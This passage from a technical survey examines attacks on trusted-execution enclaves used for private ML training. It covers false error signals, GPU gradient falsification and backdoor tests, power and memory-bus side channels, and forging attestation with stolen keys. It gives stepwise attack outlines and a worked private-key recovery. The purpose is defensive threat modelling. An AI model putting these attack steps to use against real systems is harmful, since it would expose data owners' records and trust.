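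The runtimes' developers fixed the problem in software. The first patches to Microsoft's Open Enclave and Fortanix's Rust runtime reset only the main control settings, and Alder and colleagues could still force the x87 unit to produce invalid results. Both projects then followed the researchers' recommendation to restore the processor's entire extended state on every entry, as Intel had done in version 2.8 of its development kit. Attestation measures the runtime, so a data owner can check for a fixed version.

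A host can also interfere by reporting events that never happened. *SIGY* (Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues, 2024) sent enclaves false error signals, which made them run their own error-handling code at the wrong moment. One example program keeps a running average and restores the previous value after an arithmetic error. A false error after each new number keeps the average at zero. Seven of the 14 SGX frameworks examined, including Gramine, were vulnerable. If a training program skips a batch after such an error, the host could discard batches by sending false errors.

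Neural networks seem harder to influence precisely with false signals. Sridhara and colleagues treat a small network as their worst case, and needed 186 billion false signals to bias its output. Intel's development kit rejects these signals on processors with the second version of SGX, which record inside the enclave why it stopped.

### Catching a GPU that returns false results

If a GPU outside the enclave does the arithmetic, the host can simply return false gradients. Checking every result inside the enclave would remove most of the speed advantage. Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin (2020), in *GOAT*, propose checking a random sample of training steps:

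1. The enclave chooses the batch and all other random values for the step, and sends them to the GPU.
2. The GPU computes the gradient and returns it.
3. The enclave clips the gradient, limiting every entry to a narrow range, and updates the parameters.
4. The enclave decides at random whether to check the step. If so, it saves what it needs and recomputes the step later, while the GPU continues training.
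5. If every check succeeds, the enclave signs the finished model. If any fails, it refuses to sign.

Let B be the number of training steps, p꜀ the share that the GPU falsifies and pᵥ the share that the enclave checks. The chance of catching at least one false step is

1 − (1 − p꜀)^(B·pᵥ).

If the GPU falsifies 1% of the steps, the chance of catching it is 63% after 100 checks, 95% after 300, and 99.9% after 688. In a run of 23,400 steps, 688 checks cover only 2.9% of the work.

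The calculation depends on how many false steps the attacker needs. A single false step in that run would go undetected 97% of the time, and without a limit on its size, one gradient could ruin the model or move it wherever the attacker wanted. To prevent this, the enclave clips gradients. In the CIFAR-10 tests, it limited gradient entries to 0.0005, and the learning rate was 0.1. Under the plain update rule, a parameter can move by at most 0.00005 per step, so shifting it by 0.01 takes at least 200 steps. In separate tests without an attack, clipping had little effect on accuracy when the learning rate was suitable.

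Asvadishirehjini and colleagues tried to plant backdoors with six triggers, varying when the attack started and what share of the pictures in each batch was altered. Attacks spread over random steps never succeeded, and those that worked needed long stretches of false steps. The guarantee therefore depends partly on experimental results, and an attacker with a more efficient backdoor would need fewer false steps and be harder to catch.

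The paper reports that GOAT trains 2 to 20 times as fast as an enclave alone. In one example, the attacker falsifies five steps in every 100,000, and checking about a tenth of all steps catches the attacker with 99.9% probability. By the formula, reaching that probability takes about 138,000 checks, which is a tenth of the steps only in a run of about 1.4 million. In a run of 100,000 steps with five false ones, checking a tenth would catch the attacker only 41% of the time. *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2023) reports the same range of speed-ups for GINN, a later system by the same researchers.

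Part of the speed comes from checking matrix products without recomputing them. To test whether AB = C, the enclave picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. For N × N matrices, this takes on the order of N² operations instead of N³, and a wrong product is very unlikely to pass. The test made checking about 2.2 times as fast for VGG networks but only 1.2 times as fast for ResNets.

GOAT gives the GPU the training data unencrypted, so it suits public data such as pictures of traffic signs. DarKnight hides the inputs and checks the results of all the work it sends to GPUs. Hashemi and colleagues state that it detects false results even if all but one of the GPUs return them.

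Random checking also depends on the host being unable to restart the run freely. When GOAT selects a step to check, the enclave saves extra data, and a host that traces memory pages might notice. If the host had falsified that step, it could kill the program before the check and resume from the last checkpoint. The enclave would then make a new random choice, and the host could repeat this until the false step went unchecked. Nobody seems to have tested this attack. An enclave could limit it by counting restarts in protected hardware and refusing to sign the model after too many.

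## Why are power, electromagnetic and hardware attacks excluded, and do the exclusions hold?

Someone beside a server could attach a probe to measure its processor's power use, or pick up the radio signals it gives off. TENNOR's threat model explicitly excludes power measurement, and some designers rule it out by excluding all side channels. The usual reason is that the attacker needs equipment close to the chip, and data centres restrict who can get near the machines. But software has sometimes taken similar measurements, and the equipment has become much cheaper.

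### What a probe can measure

A processor uses power when its transistors switch, and how many switch depends partly on the data. Kisand and Randmets note that an instruction can draw noticeably more or less power depending on how many 1s its inputs contain. A single measurement is mostly noise, so the attacker records many and checks which guess at the secret predicts them best. The same switching produces electromagnetic radiation, which a small probe can pick up from one area of the chip.

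Such measurements work well on small devices. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (Sanjaya and Mishra, 2026) measured the power use of two microcontrollers as they classified pictures, to infer which pictures the network had trained on. In the best case, the attack ranked a training picture above an unfamiliar one about 91% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The attacker needed physical access, knowledge of the network's architecture, and similar pictures and an identical device to practise on. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes BarraCUDA, an attack that recovered the weights of convolutional layers from the electromagnetic emissions of NVIDIA GPUs. Both attacks targeted trained networks, not the training process.

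A server is a harder target because dozens of cores work at once and each instruction may process many numbers. Kisand and Randmets wrote in 2025 that nobody had published an attack of this kind on modern Intel processors, except ones that reveal which instructions the chip is executing. They did not rule out stronger attacks.

The standard defence is to split every secret value into random shares that add up to it, and to compute only on the shares. This adds a lot of computation to a neural network. If the program splits both the weights W and the input x in two, the product (W₁ + W₂)(x₁ + x₂) takes four multiplications instead of one, and activation functions need more complicated methods. Kisand and Randmets recommend the technique only for the most critical code, such as key handling.

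### When the attacker owns the machine

Restricting physical access to a server keeps out strangers, but not the company that runs it. A hospital that wants to hide its records from a cloud company's staff can use an enclave to protect the records from remote intruders and from administrators who never enter the building, but it still has to trust any technicians who can open the server.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) points out that processor makers design server TEEs to rely on the operator for physical security, while many applications use a TEE precisely to avoid trusting the operator. The clearest examples are blockchain networks that anyone can join with a machine at home, provided it passes attestation. The same problem arises in training when one of several hospitals hosts the enclave that holds all their records, or when a company rents computers from strangers.

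Mohammadi and colleagues add that cameras, drones and other devices outside data centres are often physically accessible. If such a device trains someone else's model on its owner's data and uses a TEE to hide the model from the owner, the owner is the attacker and can measure the device for as long as they like.

### Power readings that software can take

Intel processors report their electricity use to software through an interface called Running Average Power Limit (RAPL). PLATYPUS, an attack published in 2021, used RAPL as a side channel without physical access to the machine. According to Kisand and Randmets, the attack took up to 20,000 readings a second and could distinguish instructions and some features of the data they processed. At that rate, each reading covered about 150,000 cycles of a 3 GHz processor, but a hostile operating system can get finer detail by making the enclave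 attempt the same instruction repeatedly and averaging the readings.

PLATYPUS recovered AES encryption keys from an SGX enclave and from the Linux kernel in 26 hours. With control of the operating system, it recovered RSA keys in 100 minutes. A training enclave could be a convenient target for the AES attack, because it may run for days and decrypt every batch with the same key, and the host already has the ciphertexts to compare with its power readings. This is inferred from how training works and has not been tested. An owner could reduce the risk by encrypting different parts of the dataset with different keys.

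Later work used power readings to attack neural networks. Park and colleagues list one attack that recovered parameters from networks in SGX, but it worked only on networks with ReLU layers and required the attacker to know the architecture. Another, DeepTheft, recovered architectures but did not consider a TEE. Both attacks targeted trained models. As with page and timing traces, the architecture attack should carry over to training better than the parameter attack.

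Intel responded to PLATYPUS by making the power readings less accurate. Park and colleagues report that microcode updates (changes to the low-level instructions that control a processor) now obscure them whenever SGX is enabled. This makes the attack harder, but Kisand and Randmets cite later research that still extracted information from enclaves. They also note that someone with physical access can measure the power directly. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on "out-of-band remote" power attacks against both SGX and TDX. The term usually refers to a server's separate management hardware, which restrictions on RAPL would not necessarily cover.

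Attackers have also changed the power supply through software. In Plundervolt, an attacker with control of the operating system lowered the processor's voltage until it made errors inside an enclave. Intel's fix lets a remote owner check through attestation that software can no longer do this. Researchers then built VoltPillager, a cheap device that sends the same commands over wires on the motherboard, and used it to recover keys from enclaves. A third attack, PMFault, lowered the voltage through a Supermicro server board's management controller, which attackers could reach remotely because of software flaws. Supermicro fixed that software, but Kisand and Randmets warn that a motherboard can contain other firmware that attestation doesn't measure.

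### GATEBLEED and the matrix unit

Intel's server processors since the fourth-generation Xeon Scalable have a matrix-multiplication unit, AMX, which speeds up training and inference. To save electricity, the processor powers the unit down in stages when it is idle. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) reports that a multiplication takes about 50 cycles when the unit is fully on and up to 20,000 after a long pause. In the paper's attack, a program on the same core as the victim times its own multiplication, and a fast result shows that the victim used the unit recently.

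The length of the delay depends on when the unit was last used, not on the numbers being multiplied, so a network that performs the same multiplications for every input reveals little this way. The researchers therefore attacked networks that sometimes skip part of the computation. An early-exit network stops partway through if its confidence in an answer is high enough, and confidence tends to be higher on data the network was trained on.

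The researchers tested a language network with 24 layers that could stop after the twelfth. The attacker submits a record, times the matrix unit to learn whether the network stopped early, and guesses from this whether the record was in the training set. The attack identified 78% of the training records and wrongly flagged 16% of the others, for an accuracy of 81%, compared with 50% by chance. The attacker doesn't need the network's answer or confidence. In a separate test, the researchers detected early exits in such a network every time, so most of the errors probably arose because confidence is an imperfect sign of membership.

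The attacker has to run code on the victim's core, know how the library uses the matrix unit, and get the network to process the record being tested. The first is easy for a hostile operating system. Kalyanapu and colleagues saw the same delays inside an SGX enclave but do not describe running the membership test in one.

The test was also on inference. A training program normally computes every layer, because it needs gradients for all of them, so there would be no early exits to detect. But a mixture of experts would still send different inputs through different parts of the network during training. When one of two experts had at least eight more layers than the other, the researchers always identified which had run. Their accuracy fell to 69% when the difference was three layers, and to 46%, no better than guessing, when it was two. Experts of equal size would presumably be safe from this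 version of the attack.

Intel confirmed the findings, and in June 2024 Lenovo released a firmware update that mitigates the most serious variants. Keeping the unit fully on would also remove the signal, but it increased power consumption by up to 12%. Keeping it in its slowest state made programs 35% slower. Kalyanapu and colleagues think the most practical defence is for the operating system to power the unit down whenever it switches between programs. That protects ordinary programs from each other but not an enclave from the operating system, so an enclave's program would have to issue its own dummy multiplications.

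### Flaws that let software read an enclave

Some processor flaws broke SGX's basic guarantee by letting outside software read an enclave's memory directly. The first well-known case was Foreshadow, which two research teams discovered independently and disclosed in August 2018. To save time, a processor starts executing instructions before it finishes checking whether they are allowed, and discards the results if they are not. Foreshadow made the processor use enclave data from its fastest cache before the check finished. The discarded work left traces in the cache that let the attacker recover the data. Intel released patches and changed the design of later processors.

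The patches for Foreshadow and related flaws did not prevent SGAxe, described by van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues, in *SGAxe*. They tested a fully updated machine and could read an enclave's memory even while the enclave was idle, so branch-free or oblivious code would not have helped. They used this to attack the special Intel enclave that signs attestation reports:

1. They extracted the key with which that enclave seals its stored data.
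2. They used the sealing key to decrypt the enclave's private attestation key.
3. They signed a false report with the attestation key, so a program with no protection at all passed as a genuine enclave.

Van Schaik and colleagues also showed that an attacker with an enclave's sealing key can read its stored data, change it and seal it again. If a training program seals its checkpoints, a host with the key could alter the model directly.

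They told Intel in October 2019, and Intel said it would release a microcode fix on June 9, 2020. Such fixes restore protection only on machines that install them, which is why attestation includes a machine's patch level. Kisand and Randmets describe a later flaw, ÆPIC Leak, that exposed attestation keys within seconds. Since November 29, 2022, a machine has passed Intel's remote attestation only if it has the updates for that flaw.

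AMD's attestation has a similar weakness that may be harder to repair. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on Milan, AMD's third generation of EPYC server processors. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's small security processor, then extracted the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation key. An update can fix the flaw they used, but presumably cannot replace a seed stored in the chip's fuses. As the paper's title suggests, someone who already has the seed could probably make an outdated machine appear up to date.

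### Reading and altering memory traffic

Physical attacks on memory became much cheaper in 2025. Earlier, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues recorded an enclave's access patterns by watching the wires between the processor and its memory. This worked because SGX encrypts the contents of memory but not the addresses. Chuang and colleagues cite that work for an estimate that the equipment costs about $170,000. They built their own for under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron.

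Each of the three attacks from 2025 uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Memory | Platforms | Method | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | SGX and SEV-SNP | Redirects memory addresses | Read and write access to SGX memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | SGX | Records encrypted traffic | SGX attestation keys |
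| TEE.fail | DDR5 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP | Records encrypted traffic | The key that certifies SGX and TDX attestation; signing keys from a program under SEV-SNP |

The interposer for Battering RAM costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where much of the work took place. It behaves normally while the machine starts, so it passes the processor's checks. When the attacker later flips a switch, the interposer redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025), which lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents. Newer server processors lack the hash tree that would detect the replay.

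WireTap and TEE.fail use the ciphertext side channel. A host that can't read ciphertext through software can read it from the memory bus instead, even on AMD's Zen 5 processors with ciphertext hiding turned on. Chuang and colleagues used TEE.fail to extract the key behind Intel's attestation as follows:

1. Their interposer could watch only one of at least 16 memory channels, so they modified the operating system to place the enclave's important pages on that channel.
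2. They flushed the processor's caches to force each access out to memory, and used a controlled channel to pause the enclave at the right moments.
3. They waited for Intel's enclave to produce a signature. For each signature, the program picks a new secret number k. It then uses a few bits of k at a time to look up entries in a table.
4. Equal values produced equal ciphertexts, so they could match each value the program looked up to a table entry and read off the bits of k.

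The signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, where

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n.

Here h is the hash of the signed message, d is the private key and n is a public constant. Anyone who learns k can therefore compute

d = r⁻¹(sk − h) mod n.

For a small example, let n = 101, r = 5, h = 20 and s = 56, and suppose the attacker has found that k = 10. Then sk is 560, which leaves a remainder of 55 when divided by 101. Subtracting h gives 35, and dividing by r gives the private key, 7.

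Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes about three minutes and also requires a compromised operating system kernel. In the threat models of most training schemes, the attacker already controls the kernel. The machine that Chuang and colleagues attacked had Intel's "UpToDate" status, the best status a data owner can ask for.

Both manufacturers replied that physical attacks are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack extends to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6, but does not change the company's position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation. After Battering RAM, Intel suggested that a form of memory encryption in some Xeon processors could give additional protection, according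 to SecurityWeek. But SGX and TDX already use this encryption on recent processors, according to Kisand and Randmets.

A microcode update cannot change the memory encryption, so a real fix requires new processors. The older SGX in personal computers resisted these attacks because its encryption varied with every write. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that Intel dropped that version partly for performance reasons, and concludes that waiting for a hardware fix is not realistic. Plinius assumes that enclave memory stays protected even if an attacker can handle everything outside the processor. That assumption was reasonable for the processors Plinius was designed for, but it does not hold on current servers.

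### What a stolen attestation key does to a training job

With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can get the training data without watching a single training step:

1. The attacker extracts the key from any suitable machine, perhaps one bought second-hand.
2. When the data owner sends a challenge, an ordinary program on the attacker's computer writes a false report. The report contains the measurement of the training program that the owner expects, along with a public key that the attacker controls.
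3. The attacker signs the report. The owner's checks all succeed, because the signature traces back to Intel and the report shows an up-to-date machine running the right program.
4. The owner encrypts the data key for the supposed enclave. The attacker decrypts it and reads the whole dataset.

Oblivious algorithms, padding and shuffling give no protection here, because the attacker never has to run the program that contains them. The attacker can also present any model as the result of honest training.

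The physical attack can happen on a different machine from the one doing the training. An intruder who controls only the software of a well-guarded server could redirect the owner's connection to a false enclave, which signs its report with a key taken from that other machine. Excluding physical attacks because the data centre is secure therefore leaves the owner exposed, unless they also check which machine signed the report. Even a job that began in a genuine enclave is at risk if the owner has to resend the data key after a crash, because the host can kill the job and put a false enclave in its place.

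A stolen attestation key puts schemes with several parties at greater risk. In Citadel, each data owner's enclave receives the model's weights after attestation, so a data owner with a stolen key could take the model. In OLIVE, a fake enclave on the server would receive every participant's update in plaintext, so hiding the positions of the entries would give no protection.

GPU attestation doesn't solve the problem either, because a fake virtual machine can report anything about the GPU it is supposed to check. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation report from a different computer as their own, and ran GPU programs without TEE protection while appearing to use NVIDIA's confidential computing.

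Owners can limit the damage by accepting reports only from particular processors known to be in a secure place. A key stolen from another machine then fails the check. This requires attestation that identifies the machine. Van Schaik and colleagues explain that SGX's older system had an anonymous mode in which an attacker with one stolen key could forge signatures for a group of millions of processors. Intel did not recommend that mode by default. Several blockchain projects are now adopting lists of approved processors or checks on a machine's location, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to establish that a confidential virtual machine runs in a data centre. All these methods require the owner to trust whoever controls access to the building, which is part of the trust the enclave was meant to make unnecessary.

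### Improbable attacks and unstoppable ones

Designers exclude some attacks because they are unlikely and others, such as denial of service, because they have no good defence. A hostile host can always switch off the machine or refuse to run the enclave, and no cryptography can prevent this. On older SGX processors, it can also tamper with the enclave's memory, which makes the whole system hang until someone restarts it. Excluding denial of service is reasonable because the harm is easy to notice and the owner loses only time and some computation, not records. The exclusion should not extend to repeated restarts, which can reveal more about the data.

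Power measurement and memory interposers are also hard to stop, but they can expose the entire dataset, and the victim may never notice. If a scheme excludes them only because its designers have no defence, the exclusion doesn't show how likely they are. Similarly, when Intel and AMD call an attack "out of scope", they mean only that they don't promise protection against it, so a data owner still has to work out who could carry it out.

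Excluding an attack as improbable relies on assumptions that can become outdated. For example, the price of equipment fell from an estimated $170,000 to under $1,000, and PLATYPUS showed that power can be measured without a probe. The description of a scheme should therefore list each excluded attack, along with what the attacker would need and gain, who in the intended setting could carry it out, and the date and processor models to which the judgement applies.

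The threat model for a scheme that pools medical records might read: "We assume that nobody can attach hardware to the server, and that the data owners accept attestation only from processors on an agreed list. Anyone with physical access could probably obtain every record, using equipment that cost less than $1,000 in 2025. We have no defence against this, so the hospital hosting the server must be one that the others would trust with their records." Some hospitals would refuse these terms, but they could do so before sending any data.
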